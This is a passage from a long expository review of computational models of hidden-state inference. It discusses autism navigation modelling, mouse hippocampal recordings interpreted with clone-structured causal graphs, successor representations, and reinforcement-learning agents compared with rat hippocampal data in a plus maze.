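*Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation* (Chen, Noel and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 14 autistic and 25 neurotypical people in the firefly task. The autistic participants took more curved paths and accelerated faster at the start. In the fitted models, they tended to underestimate how fast they were turning, which would make them turn too far, and their penalty for moving the joystick was smaller.

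For any single parameter, however, the difference between the groups was small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates. The groups separated better when Chen and colleagues considered the parameters jointly. We would expect this from the reaching example, where the movements determine K exactly but leave ε and q/r undetermined. There is therefore stronger evidence that the groups differ in some combination of assumptions and costs than there is about which assumptions and costs differ. But Chen and colleagues chose the combination that best separated these 39 people, and they don't report how well it would classify anyone else.

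*Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* addresses part of the same problem, inferring goals rather than mistaken beliefs. The study simulated agents that tried to control either their position or their speed, then looked for signs of each goal in real behaviour. Experimenters can tell people which strategy to use, which lets them check the method against a known answer before relying on it for monkeys.

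Schrater and Pitkow also contributed to *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, which comes closer to the test that Wu, Kwon and colleagues ran on their network. The researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys as they moved freely between feeding sites. The task variables represented in the monkeys' neural activity predicted their next choices better than the true variables did. This fits the idea that animals act on an internal model that differs from the real world. But the researchers started from the task's own variables, whereas inverse rational control would first infer each monkey's beliefs from its actions and then look for those beliefs in its neural activity.

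No published study appears to have carried out that whole sequence in a living animal, but the behavioural data for it are improving. In 2026, *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics* reported on three macaques in a foraging task that independently varied the timing of rewards and the reliability of sensory cues. Experimenters need such independent changes to tell beliefs from preferences. The study leaves neural questions to future work.

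## Mice in look-alike corridors: how the hippocampus learns hidden states

Inverse rational control starts with an animal that has already learned its task, and the dopamine models started with the right hidden states built in, so neither shows how an animal discovers hidden states. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, while mice made such a discovery. They followed thousands of neurons in each of 11 mice, for days or weeks, as the mice learned to tell apart two nearly identical virtual corridors. The hippocampus is best known for place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot.

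### Two corridors and one cue

Each mouse ran on a floating ball with its head held still, while screens showed it moving down a corridor 230 centimetres long. The walls were plain grey except for a pattern between 60 and 100 centimetres, a near zone starting at 130 centimetres and a far zone starting at 180. Each zone had its own markings, and a brick wall stood at the end of the corridor. After each run, the screens went dark for two seconds before the next trial, which could be in either corridor.

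The early pattern was the only visible difference between the corridors, and it indicated whether water was available in the near or far zone. After the first few sessions, the mouse got the water only if it licked in the correct zone. Licking anywhere else carried no penalty.

*Mapmaking in the mind*, an announcement from Janelia, the research campus where the team worked, compares the corridors to the floors of a hotel. A guest might not know how far along the corridor they are or which floor they are on, and the mice had both problems. Each corridor had four grey stretches that looked alike: before the pattern, between the pattern and the near zone, between the zones, and after the far zone. A mouse could work out which stretch it was in from the last landmark it had passed. But each stretch and each zone looked the same in both corridors, so to know which corridor it was in, the mouse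 had to remember the pattern after it had gone from view.

The mice learned over about nine daily sessions, with 80 to 200 trials in each. Their licking passed through four stages:

- they licked all along the corridor;
- they licked in both zones;
- they licked in both zones but stopped once they had found water;
- they licked only in the correct zone.

The licking strategy in the third stage already works almost perfectly in the near corridor, where the mouse licks at the near zone, drinks and stops. In the far corridor, the mouse licks at the near zone, gets nothing, and often keeps licking until it reaches the far zone. This requires the mouse to remember only whether it has had its water. In the fourth stage, it also has to remember the pattern. The stages overlapped, and the four kinds of licking together explained only about 37% of the variation in the mice's behaviour.

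### Look-alike places come apart

The researchers imaged about 4,700 cells per mouse in an average session, and could track nearly 4,000 of them from one session to the next. They listed each cell's average activity for every 5 centimetres of each corridor, and measured the correlation between the lists for different places. A correlation near 1 means the cells respond to two places in almost the same way, and one near 0 means the two patterns are unrelated.

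In most mice, the grey stretches at first produced moderately similar activity. Activity for different stretches of the same corridor separated first, and its correlation had dropped considerably by the third session. Activity for matching stretches in the two corridors took longer to separate. It generally separated earlier for the stretch just before the far zone than for the one just before the near zone. This was the order on average, but in some mice the activity was well separated from the beginning.

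Sun and colleagues leave the order largely unexplained. It possibly arises because the mouse has only the pattern to tell it which corridor it is in before the near zone, but between the zones it also knows whether it found water in the near zone. The licking stages fit this explanation, since mice learned to stop licking after a drink before they learned to skip the wrong zone. However, a mouse that has just drunk behaves differently from one still trying for water, which could account for some of the early separation between the zones. The researchers excluded moments when the mouse was nearly still, but this does not remove differences in licking.

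In most mice, hippocampal activity in the grey stretches at the start and end of the corridors never came to differ between corridors. At the start, the mouse can't know which corridor it is in. At the end, it could know, but the answer no longer affects what happens next. A simple memory of the pattern could have lasted to the end, so activity that drops the distinction once it stops mattering looks more like a representation of hidden states, meaning conditions that affect the future.

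Sun and colleagues call the final result an "orthogonalized state machine". A state machine is a set of conditions, called states, with rules for which can follow which. For example, a coin switches a turnstile from locked to unlocked, and a push switches it back. "Orthogonalized" means that each state has its own pattern of neural activity, nearly uncorrelated with the others, or in geometric terms, at nearly right angles to them. The mouse remembers the early pattern through the state its hippocampus is in. The hippocampus goes through one sequence of states after one pattern and a different sequence after the other, and the two sequences meet again at the end.

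Individual neurons changed in several ways to produce this. Some that had responded to several grey stretches came to respond to only one. Some that had been active in both corridors fell silent in one, and others that had been silent became active in just one. Splitter cells are neurons that respond differently to the same place depending on the animal's route or situation. The recordings showed a continuum from place cells to splitter cells, and neurons moved along it with training.

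Two further experiments, each with three mice, tested whether the learned states were useful in new conditions. When the researchers replaced the early patterns with new ones, the mice needed an average of 147 trials to learn the new pair, compared with 483 for the original. Activity changed little except at the patterns themselves, which suggests the mice attached the new patterns to the states they already had.

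In the other experiment, the researchers occasionally lengthened the grey stretch before the near zone. In the near corridor, the cells that normally fired just before the near zone kept firing throughout the extra distance. In the far corridor, activity soon shifted to the pattern normally seen before the far zone, as if the mouse thought it had already passed the near one. When the near zone appeared, the activity jumped back to match it.

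### A graph with clones

The researchers compared the recordings with a clone-structured causal graph, which is a kind of hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model has the hidden states, transitions and observations of a POMDP but no rewards, and here no actions either. Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022), in *Space is a latent sequence*, had already proposed the clone graph as an account of the hippocampus. In their theory, a map of space emerges as the brain learns sequences of observations, and this explains splitter cells among other findings.

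In a clone graph, several hidden states, called clones, can produce the same observation, but each clone produces only that one. This link is fixed, so the graph only has to learn the probability that one clone follows another.

In a small example, half the trials consist of pattern A, grey, water, and the other half of pattern B, grey, no water. Grey, the one repeated observation, has two clones. At first, each clone leads to water with probability 0.5, but the two patterns differ slightly in how often they lead to clone 1, with probability 0.6 for pattern A and 0.4 for pattern B.

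The graph learns by the Baum–Welch algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first works out how probable each clone was on each trial, given everything the graph observed before and after. For an A trial, the probability of clone 1 is

0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

On a B trial it is 0.4. The second step resets the transition probabilities to match these results. Clone 1 now accounts for 60% of the trials with water and 40% of those without, so its probability of leading to water rises to 0.6. In the next round, the probability of clone 1 on an A trial is

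0.6 × 0.6 ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.69

The small initial difference keeps growing:

| Rounds of learning | Probability that A leads to clone 1 | Probability that clone 1 leads to water | Predicted probability of water after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

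After five rounds, the clones stand for "grey after A" and "grey after B". The prediction would have stayed at 0.5 forever with only one clone for grey, or with two clones whose starting values were exactly equal, since nothing would have made those two differ.

The graph uses the water at the end of the trial to infer which clone it was in earlier. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary learning in its own framework, where each belief uses only the observations so far. The clones in that study distinguished 105 places that had only six tile colours between them.

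In POMDP terms, the probabilities of the clones are a belief and the transitions between clones are an internal model. The true hidden states are not specified in advance and must be learned. Sun and colleagues represented each 10 centimetres of the two corridors with one of eight symbols, giving 26 symbols per trial. They gave each symbol 100 clones, far more than the task needs. The trained graph used separate chains of clones for the middle parts of the two corridors and the same clones for the equivalent parts. During training, its beliefs about look-alike places separated in the same average order as the neural activity in the mice.

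### Other networks on the same corridors

The researchers trained several other models on nearly the same sequences. Most learned by backpropagation to predict the next symbol. They included ordinary recurrent networks, LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that control what they store) and transformers (the networks behind large language models), which process a window of recent inputs instead of carrying activity forward. The exception was a network of simulated spiking neurons that learned by a local "Hebbian" rule, in which the strength of a connection depends only on the activity of the two neurons it joins.

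| Model | Separate patterns after training? | Same order of separation as the mice? |
|---|---|---|
| Clone graph | Yes | Yes |
| Spiking network with a local rule | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network whose units compete | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network whose units don't compete | No | Not applicable |
| LSTM | Only with a penalty for correlated activity | Not applicable |
| Transformer | No | Not applicable |

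The networks that failed to separate the patterns still predicted the next symbol very accurately, because a prediction can depend on a small part of a network's activity. If two places produce the same activity in 99 units and different activity in one, the two patterns are almost perfectly correlated, but a readout that relies on the remaining unit can distinguish the places every time. A decoder would find the hidden state in such a network as easily as in a clone graph, so the mouse recordings distinguish between these models in a way that decoding alone could not.

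In the networks that succeeded, units competed, with a few active ones suppressing the rest. The recurrent networks did this by requiring the units' activities to add up to 1. A clone graph's beliefs are probabilities, so they also add up to 1, and once one state has all the probability, the patterns for different states can't overlap. The graph's match to the final pattern in mice is therefore partly built in. This match supports the idea that CA1 activity is sparse and competitive more than it supports any particular way of learning.

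The order of learning is potentially stronger evidence, and the abstract says that the clone graph "uniquely reproduced" it. But the other networks that separated the corridors got the order wrong mainly in one way, often separating the stretch before the near zone earlier than the one before the far zone, or at the same time. This comparison also depends on how the researchers represented water. A mouse sees the zone and tastes the water together, but the clone graph takes one symbol at a time, so they put the zone's symbol before the water's. When they reversed the two, the clone graph also often separated the stretches in the wrong order, although the final graph was the same in every version they tried. A fairer test would train every model on every version of the sequence.

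*Learning produces a hippocampal cognitive map in the form of an orthogonalized state machine*, the study's 2023 preprint, credited both a hidden Markov model and the Hebbian network with capturing core aspects of learning. But in the published version, the Hebbian network reaches the right final patterns through the wrong learning trajectory. It still shows that separate states can emerge without backpropagation or error or reward signals.

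### Replies and newer models

Sun and colleagues suggest that the clone graph may have succeeded because of the Baum–Welch algorithm, its discrete states, or its separation of hidden states from observations. Their comparison doesn't show which, because the other networks differ from the graph in several of these respects. In *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs*, Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues (2026) kept the clones but replaced Baum–Welch with gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks. Their graph still recovered the layout of grid worlds in which many places look alike. If it also learned the two corridors in the same order as the mice, that would favor the graph's structure as the explanation, while reaching the same map in a different order would favor Baum–Welch.

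The newer version also addresses a practical weakness of the original graph, which needs a fixed set of symbols even though an animal never sees exactly the same image twice. Nikzad and colleagues trained their graph together with a network that sorts images into categories, using a newly drawn picture of a handwritten digit at each visit to a place. The system recovered the maps of four environments, though a person still had to choose the number of clones in advance.

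Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GATE*, built a network modelled on the loop between the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, and trained it to lick in the correct zone in a similar near-and-far task. Like the mice, their simplest version first licked along the whole track, then at both zones, and finally only at the correct one. In a larger version, the activity for the two kinds of trial gradually separated into something like the split ring that Sun and colleagues had seen in a three-dimensional summary of a mouse's neural activity, though Liu and colleagues describe the resemblance as qualitative. Their model also receives a position signal that distinguishes the grey stretches from the start, so it can't reproduce the first stage of the mice's learning, in which they came to tell those stretches apart.

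Bingman (2025), in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, questions how far the findings extend beyond the laboratory. The hippocampus evolved in animals that moved freely through complicated places, and a straight corridor barely requires navigation. Bingman also thinks a mouse could probably solve the task without an intact hippocampus. Sun and colleagues did not silence CA1, so their experiment doesn't show that the mice relied on this map when they licked. The objection matters less for explaining how such a map forms, because the hippocampus learned one whether or not the mice needed it.

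### Where reward comes in

*Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) divides models of the hippocampus into those that infer states from sequences and those that use states for reinforcement learning. The clone graph belongs to the first group. It learns by predicting observations, and water is encoded as a symbol like any other. It has no values and no policy, so it can't explain why a mouse licks.

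Another system would have to supply those, and it could use the graph's beliefs as inputs. TD learning could assign a value to each clone, as it does to each hidden state in the dopamine models. The mouse would then learn the states through prediction and their values through reward. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues divided these two tasks between the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia in much the same way.

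This experiment doesn't rule out that reward also shapes the states directly. The Value RNN, which learns only from reward, would probably separate the same stretches because they differ in how soon water will come. Sun and colleagues suggest replacing the water with new sights that have no value to the mouse. If the hippocampus still separated the corridors, predicting observations would be enough. If it didn't, reward would seem to be necessary, although the mouse might also be bored and paying less attention.

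*Modeling flexible behavior with remapping-based hippocampal sequence learning* (2026) describes a model that combines the two kinds of learning in a simple maze. When its predictions fail, the model splits one observed place into two internal states, depending on where the agent came from. The agent can then learn a different next move for each state.

### A map of expected future states

A more general way to connect states and rewards is the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993. For each pair of states i and j, it stores how often the agent can expect to be in j if it starts from i, with later visits discounted:

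M(i, j) = E[1(sₜ = j) + γ 1(sₜ₊₁ = j) + γ² 1(sₜ₊₂ = j) + …], starting from sₜ = i

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the agent is in state j at that step and 0 if it isn't. The value of state i is the sum of these expected visits, each multiplied by the reward R available there:

V(i) = Σⱼ M(i, j) R(j)

In a simplified version of the corridors, a mouse in the grey stretch before the near zone reaches that zone in one step and the far zone in three. With γ = 0.9, its expected discounted visits to the two zones are 0.9 and 0.729. If we leave out later trials and count the water as 1, this stretch has a value of 0.9 in the near corridor and 0.729 in the far corridor. If the experimenter then moves the water in each corridor to the other zone, these two values swap. Once the mouse has learned the new rewards in the zones, it can recompute both values without relearning the map. An ordinary TD learner would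 have to correct the value of every state on the way to each zone.

The map itself can be learned by TD learning. The error for each state j is

δⱼ = 1(sₜ = j) + γM(sₜ₊₁, j) − M(sₜ, j)

This is the reward prediction error with "the agent is in state j" in place of the reward. However, the map depends on the agent's policy, so it goes out of date if the agent starts to move differently.

The standard version also assumes that the agent knows its state. *The hippocampus as a generative model* notes that this account does not include inferring hidden causes. Vértes and Sahani (2019), in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, added this step by averaging the map over the agent's belief. If a mouse in the simplified stretch is 70% sure it is in the near corridor, its expected value under the original rule is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.729 ≈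 0.85.

### Neurons that encode a whole distribution

Vértes and Sahani's model represents the belief in the firing of many neurons. Each neuron i has a tuning curve ψᵢ(s), which is how strongly it would fire if the agent were certain of being in state s. When the agent is unsure, the neuron fires at the average of this curve over the belief:

μᵢ = E[ψᵢ(s)]

Three hypothetical neurons prefer positions 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres along a track, and their bell-shaped tuning curves each have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the animal is certain it is at 1 metre, they fire at 0.25, 1 and 0.25 of their maximum. If it thinks it is equally likely to be at 0.5 or 1.5 metres, they fire at 0.50, 0.25 and 0.50. The best single estimate of position is 1 metre in both cases, but the neurons fire differently. The decoders in the firefly studies could not have revealed this difference.

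In Sun and colleagues' lengthened corridors, a code for graded belief would have shown two patterns at partial strength while the mouse was unsure where it was. They report instead that activity settled into one state or another. That looks more like a best guess than a graded belief, although the mice may have been nearly certain of the wrong location, in which case a graded code would also have shown mostly one pattern.

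The code makes the successor representation easy to compute. Vértes and Sahani assume that a matrix T turns the present activity μ into the activity expected one step later. The expected activity over the whole future is then

μ + γTμ + γ²T²μ + … = (I − γT)⁻¹ μ

where I is the identity matrix. A brain wouldn't need to invert a matrix to get this result. It could learn the answer by TD learning, or let a recurrent network with connections γT settle while μ drives it.

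The model learns in two alternating phases. In the "wake" phase, it infers beliefs from real observations and adjusts T to reduce the gap between the activity it predicted and the activity it inferred next. In the "sleep" phase, it generates sequences of states and observations from its internal model. The true states in these sequences are known because the model generated them, so it can use the sequences to learn to infer states from observations.

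Vértes and Sahani connect the sleep phase to replay, in which hippocampal neurons fire in rapid sequences while an animal rests. Researchers often interpret replay as planning, but it could also train the brain to infer hidden states. In 2019, Stella and colleagues found that rats that had explored freely had replays resembling random walks the animals had never taken, roughly what the sleep phase would produce. Each phase learns from the other's output, so if the internal model is wrong, the practice sequences will be wrong too.

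### Finding a way round a wall

Vértes and Sahani tested the model in a simulated square box, 1 unit wide, with a wall inside it. The agent moved 0.06 units at a time and received a reading of its position with a typical error of 0.1 units in each direction. They compared three agents. One knew its true position, one treated its noisy readings as correct, and one inferred its position with the model.

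When the agents moved at random, the learned values reflected the wall for the first and third agents but not for the second. This is because the errors in the readings are larger than a single step, so an agent near the wall often gets readings that place it on the other side. An agent that takes these readings literally seems to pass through the wall. The third agent's internal model includes which movements are possible, so it can discount such readings.

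The agents then learned where to go over 500 episodes of 500 steps each. In 100 test episodes from random starting points, the agent that inferred its position and the agent that was given it both reached the reward. The agent that relied directly on its readings did much worse. The researchers built part of the information about the wall into the model by cutting off some of the tuning curves there to limit errors. Unlike the clone graph, the model also didn't have to discover how many states there were, because every state was a position in a known space.

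Its values are also limited because they average over the possible states, which leaves out the value of information, as the tiger problem shows. This didn't matter in the box, because every step gave a reading without a penalty. An agent in the tiger problem that valued its beliefs this way and could also wait without a penalty would wait forever rather than take a penalty of 1 to listen.

*Contextual inference through flexible integration of environmental features and behavioural outcomes* (2026) applies the successor representation to a problem closer to the two corridors. Its agents infer which context they are in and learn a separate map for each. Their internal variables then behave like splitter cells, which fire differently in the same place depending on the context.

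Splitter cells therefore can't show whether CA1 represents the current state or the expected future, but the overlap between activity patterns for different places in the same corridor might. The grey stretches before the two zones are 50 centimetres apart, or five steps of 10 centimetres. In a clone graph with no uncertainty about the current state, their patterns don't overlap. In a successor representation of a long one-way track with γ = 0.9, the two stretches share most of their future, and the overlap (the cosine of the angle between the two patterns) is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With γ = 0.5, it drops to 0.03. The patterns for the different grey stretches became almost completely uncorrelated in trained mice, so if CA1 does hold a map of expected future states, the map can't extend far ahead.

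## Rats in a plus maze: a reinforcement learning agent compared with hippocampal recordings

The clone graph learns the hidden states of look-alike corridors but has no way of choosing actions. In *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) instead trained artificial agents to find reward in a simulated maze, then compared the agents' activity with recordings from the hippocampus of rats that had run a real maze.

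The maze has four arms in the shape of a plus. On each trial, the experimenter places the rat at the end of the north or south arm and blocks the arm opposite. The rat runs to the junction and has to turn into the east or west arm, only one of which has food. Malagon-Vina, Ciocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Fluid network dynamics in the prefrontal cortex during multiple strategy switching*, used four rules for where the food was:

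| Rule | Correct turn from the south | Correct turn from the north |
|---|---|---|
| Go east | Right | Left |
| Go west | Left | Right |
| Turn right | Right | Right |
| Turn left | Left | Left |

Pedamonti and colleagues' agents had to learn only two rules, "turn right" and a place rule equivalent to "go east". The turn rule requires no memory, because the correct turn is the same from both starts. Under the place rule, the correct turn depends on where the agent started. Two markers near each start identify it, but an agent with a narrow view can no longer see them at the junction, which looks the same from both directions. The starting arm is then a hidden state, and the agent needs one bit of memory to track it.

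### An agent with a model hippocampus

Each agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network with several layers that estimates a value, Q, for every action the agent could take next. Here it can move forward, rotate left or rotate right. After each action, the error is

error = reward + γ × (highest Q at the next step) − Q of the action taken

with γ = 0.9. This is the reward prediction error of an agent that expects to choose the best action from then on. Training adjusts the connections to make the square of the error smaller.

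A map of the visible squares feeds into 50 units that represent CA3, an area of the hippocampus. These units feed a layer that represents CA1, another hippocampal area, and that layer feeds the outputs, which represent the striatum. Neurons in the brain's CA3 connect to one another, so one version of the agent has gated recurrent units in its CA3 layer, like those in the Value RNN. In the other version, the CA3 layer is feedforward, so it responds only to the current view.

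Both versions have two sets of outputs, one for each rule, and the researchers switch between them when the rule changes. Training lasted 10,000 trials, in blocks of 25 from the same start.

With a view of 3 × 3 squares, only the recurrent agent learned both rules. The feedforward agent learned the turn rule but stayed near chance on the place rule. Views of 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 squares didn't help the feedforward agent, probably because agents can't see behind themselves and the markers are behind them by the time they reach the junction. With a full view of the 9 × 9 map, the two agents did equally well.

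The feedforward agent defaulted to always turning right, which succeeds on three of the four sub-tasks: both starts under the turn rule and the south start under the place rule. The benefit of recurrence in this maze is therefore limited to the fourth, the place rule from the north. If all four sub-tasks are equally common, always turning right earns the reward on 75% of trials overall and 50% under the place rule. Pedamonti and colleagues attribute the habit to its success on three of the four sub-tasks. But the place rule has its own outputs, and always turning left would do just as well under that rule, so the preference for right may come from the layers that the two rules share.

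Two standard methods for preventing a network from forgetting old tasks did not enable the feedforward agent to learn all the sub-tasks. It failed because it had no memory of where it had started, not because it forgot old tasks. A recurrent agent also failed to learn all the sub-tasks when the researchers kept the connections within its CA3 layer fixed.

### Comparing agents with neurons

The recordings came from 612 CA1 neurons in five rats and first appeared in a 2015 study by Ciocchi and colleagues. Pedamonti and colleagues used the activity from two seconds before to four seconds after each rat reached a sensor near the food.

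They analysed it with demixed principal component analysis, which separates the influences of different task variables on a population of neurons. Suppose a neuron averages, at one moment in the trial, 8 spikes per second on correct trials and 4 on incorrect ones under the place rule, and 6 and 2 under the turn rule. Its overall average is 5. The rule moves it up or down by 1 and the outcome by 2, which accounts for all four numbers. If the first number were 10, these two effects could not account for all four, and the remainder would count as an interaction between rule and outcome. The method separates the effects this way for every neuron and time point, then finds weighted sums of neurons that capture each influence.

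The researchers called the resulting components "strategy" (the rule, with the two starts kept separate), "decision" (correct or incorrect) and "time". They took the agents' activity from midway through training, when the agents made mistakes about as often as the rats. They rescaled the components and measured how far the agents' curves were from the rats'.

| Component | Recurrent or feedforward agent, both with limited view | Recurrent agent with limited or full view |
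|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Recurrent closer to rats (p < 0.001) | Limited view closer (p < 0.001) |
| Time | Recurrent closer (p = 0.008) | Limited view closer (p < 0.001) |
| Decision | No significant difference (p = 0.83) | No significant difference (p = 0.89) |

Strategy accounted for 37% of the variance the method explained in the rats and 27% in the recurrent agent. Interactions accounted for 17% in the rats, 13% in the recurrent agent and 37% in the feedforward agent. Giving the feedforward agent a full view did not significantly change how well it matched any component.

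The decision component differed between correct and incorrect trials before the reward in both rats and agents. Pedamonti and colleagues note that rats may take different paths on correct and incorrect trials, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the hippocampus predicts success. After the reward point, the difference lasted in the rats but disappeared in the agents, and the comparison in the table leaves that period out. The p-values treat the rats' curves as a fixed target, so they don't show how much the result would vary with other rats.

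The match in strategy is the most impressive result but hard to interpret. The agent's CA3 and CA1 layers receive no signal about which rule applies, and from the south both rules require a right turn. If the agent's memory resets before each trial and its connections stay the same, its activity on those trials should be identical under both rules. The researchers recorded the activity during training, so changes in the connections could explain any difference. In rats, the strategy component could instead reflect knowledge of the rule, which these layers of the agent lack.

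The agents ranked differently when compared with the rats' behaviour. The recurrent agent matched the time that rats spent in each part of the maze better than the feedforward agent did, but its match was slightly closer when it had a full view. The evidence that a limited view makes the agent more like a rat therefore comes from the neural recordings and from tests in altered mazes.

### Longer corridors and missing landmarks

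The researchers stopped all learning for these tests. The recurrent agent had trained with a 4-step corridor but still chose correctly when the corridor was 32 steps long, so it was holding the marker in memory, not counting steps or repeating a fixed sequence of moves. With an extra, misleading marker, it chose correctly about 70% of the time, while the feedforward agent fell to chance.

Removing markers harmed the recurrent agent's performance much more under the place rule than under the turn rule. Malagon-Vina and colleagues had found the same in two rats. When they took the landmarks off the walls around the maze, the rats' success rate fell from 90% to 68% under the place rules, but only from 83% to 81% under the turn rules. Unlike the rats, agents trained with a full view failed under both rules when all the markers were gone. They depended on the markers even under the turn rule,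 which doesn't require them.

In another test, each marker appeared only some of the time. The recurrent agent succeeded on more than 60% of trials even when markers were missing 90% of the time. Pedamonti and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. But if that figure covers all four sub-tasks, an agent that always turned right would do better, and the recurrent agent did tend to turn right when it saw few markers. Training with unreliable markers raised its success by about 10% and made it wait longer at the start, as if gathering more evidence.

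### What the agent is told

The rule is a second hidden state for the rats, and it lasts for many trials. Malagon-Vina and colleagues changed it without warning whenever a rat had made 13 correct choices in 15 trials, and the rats coped with up to six changes in a session. In principle, one trial from each start is enough to identify the rule. If a rat starts in the south, turns right and finds food, the rule must be "go east" or "turn right", and a trial from the north will show which.

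To use this evidence, an animal has to remember its choices and their outcomes from one trial to the next, but the agent doesn't, because the researchers select the outputs for the current rule. When they gave it a single set of outputs and no signal about the rule, it couldn't learn all the sub-tasks. A University of Oxford announcement of the study says recurrence probably helps the brain infer hidden aspects of its environment "and select the right strategy". The simulations support the claim about inference, at least for the starting arm, but recurrence plays no part in selecting the agent's strategy.

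They also can't show that the memory is in CA3, because any circuit that stores one bit for a few seconds would solve the task. Pedamonti and colleagues acknowledge that the loop between CA1 and the entorhinal cortex could do this. The prefrontal cortex is another candidate, and earlier studies found that damaging or silencing it impairs rats' ability to switch rules. Malagon-Vina and colleagues recorded 300 neurons there and found that the pattern of activity shifted with each new rule. When an old rule returned, however, the pattern differed from the original as much as a new rule's would have. A belief about which rule applies should have returned to its earlier value, so these neurons must encode something more or something else. *Ventral Tegmental Area Dopamine Neural Activity Switches Simultaneously with Rule Representations* reports signals about the rule in both the prefrontal cortex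 and the hippocampus, recorded from four rats as they switched between two rules in a different maze.

The rats may not even have needed to remember the landmarks, which were large shapes on the surrounding walls and might have been visible from the junction. Pedamonti and colleagues argue that rats have poor eyesight and don't look at the landmarks continuously, which is reasonable but indirect. The landmark experiment removed the landmarks for the whole trial, so it shows that the rats used them but not that they remembered them. A better test would hide the landmarks after the rat leaves the start. If the rat still chose correctly under the place rule, experimenters could silence CA3 during the run to the junction. The model predicts that this would impair the rat's choices under the place rule but not under the turn rule.

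### A memory that doesn't learn

Pedamonti and colleagues built an agent with fixed CA3 connections and conclude from it that changes in these connections are important. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) show that a fixed CA3 can work with the right wiring. Their agent sees a maze in first person and has to find an invisible goal among walls that look alike. It learns 16 visual features, each rarely active. This imitates the dentate gyrus, the input stage of the hippocampus, where only a few per cent of neurons are active in any one environment.

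Each feature has its own chain of 71 CA3 units. When the agent detects the feature, the first eight units switch on, and this pulse moves one unit at each step until it runs off the end. The position of the pulse shows how long ago the agent detected the feature. An actor and a critic learn from reward how to use the chains, whose internal connections never change.

Lin and colleagues compared the chains with other kinds of memory, using either the sparse features or dense ones that were active much more often. The table shows the share of attempts in which the agent reached the goal.

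| Memory | Sparse input | Dense input |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed chains | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Fixed random recurrent network | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| LSTM with trained connections | 0.56 | 0.93 |

Fixed connections may have failed in one study and succeeded in the other because a random network mixes its inputs, while the chains keep them apart. In the plus maze, a pulse that began at the northern marker would still be travelling when the agent reached the junction, even after a corridor of 32 steps, so the agent would only have to learn which way to turn.

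The chains do best only when the input is sparse, and the LSTM with dense input has the highest score in the table. Lin and colleagues' case for the chains as a model of the hippocampus therefore depends on the sparse activity of the real dentate gyrus. The chains also keep only a record of recent sightings and don't compute a belief from it. The rest of the network has to interpret that record, which goes back about 70 steps.

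Pedamonti's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement learning models of hippocampal and cerebellar networks*, describes another way to compensate for a CA3 that can't learn. Task-specific input from a simulated cerebellum made learning faster and more stable.

### Creating contexts when predictions fail

Unlike these two agents, the model in *Modeling flexible behavior with remapping-based hippocampal sequence learning* has to work out that a rule has changed. It splits one observed place into several internal states. Its "context selector" stores patterns that combine what the agent sees with a context, and its "sequence composer", which represents the hippocampus, links these patterns into plans. If the agent sees something that its plan didn't predict, the selector switches to another context for the same sight or creates a new one. If an expected reward doesn't come, the model temporarily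 marks the plan as "no good", which makes the agent explore without erasing what it has learned. All the model's connections change by local Hebbian rules, so it doesn't need backpropagation.

In one simulation, the agent initially earned a reward for taking the shortest path. After 20 trials, it had to complete one lap of a loop before earning the reward, and after another 20, at least two laps. The model created separate contexts for the same place on different laps, and its simulated neurons came to respond to particular laps, as real hippocampal neurons do. An agent trained on both the one-lap and two-lap versions could then switch between them using only the rewards. A simple value learner that always remembered the last three places also solved the task, but took much longer because it had to learn about many unnecessary combinations of places.

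The same mechanisms could in principle represent the plus maze's junction differently for each starting arm, and then for each rule, but the published simulations don't include that maze. The model also can't merge contexts that turn out to be equivalent, and its designers set by hand how large an error must be before it changes context.

They compare the current context to a belief in a POMDP, but the model holds only one context at a time and has no probabilities for the others. This works in their simulations because the observations contain no noise and the correct choice always pays. Suppose instead that the correct choice paid 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%, with a 5% chance of a change before each trial. After one missing reward, an agent that had been certain of the rule should put the probability of a change at

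0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

and keep to its plan. The model would mark the plan as "no good" after that single failure and start looking for another.

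## Artificial agents whose beliefs can be checked against the exact answer

An experimenter recording from a rat sees only a small sample of its neurons and cannot look up what the rat believed. With an artificial agent, if the task is small enough, the researcher can read every unit in the network and calculate the correct belief at every step. The researcher can also give two agents exactly the same history, or impose a pattern of activity on a network and see what the agent does next.

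### How much the activity reveals about the belief

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tracked the memories of recurrent networks as the networks learned from reward to estimate Q, the value of each action. In one task, a T-shaped maze, the agent's first observation shows whether the treasure lies up or down. The agent must then walk along a corridor to the crossroads and turn toward the treasure.

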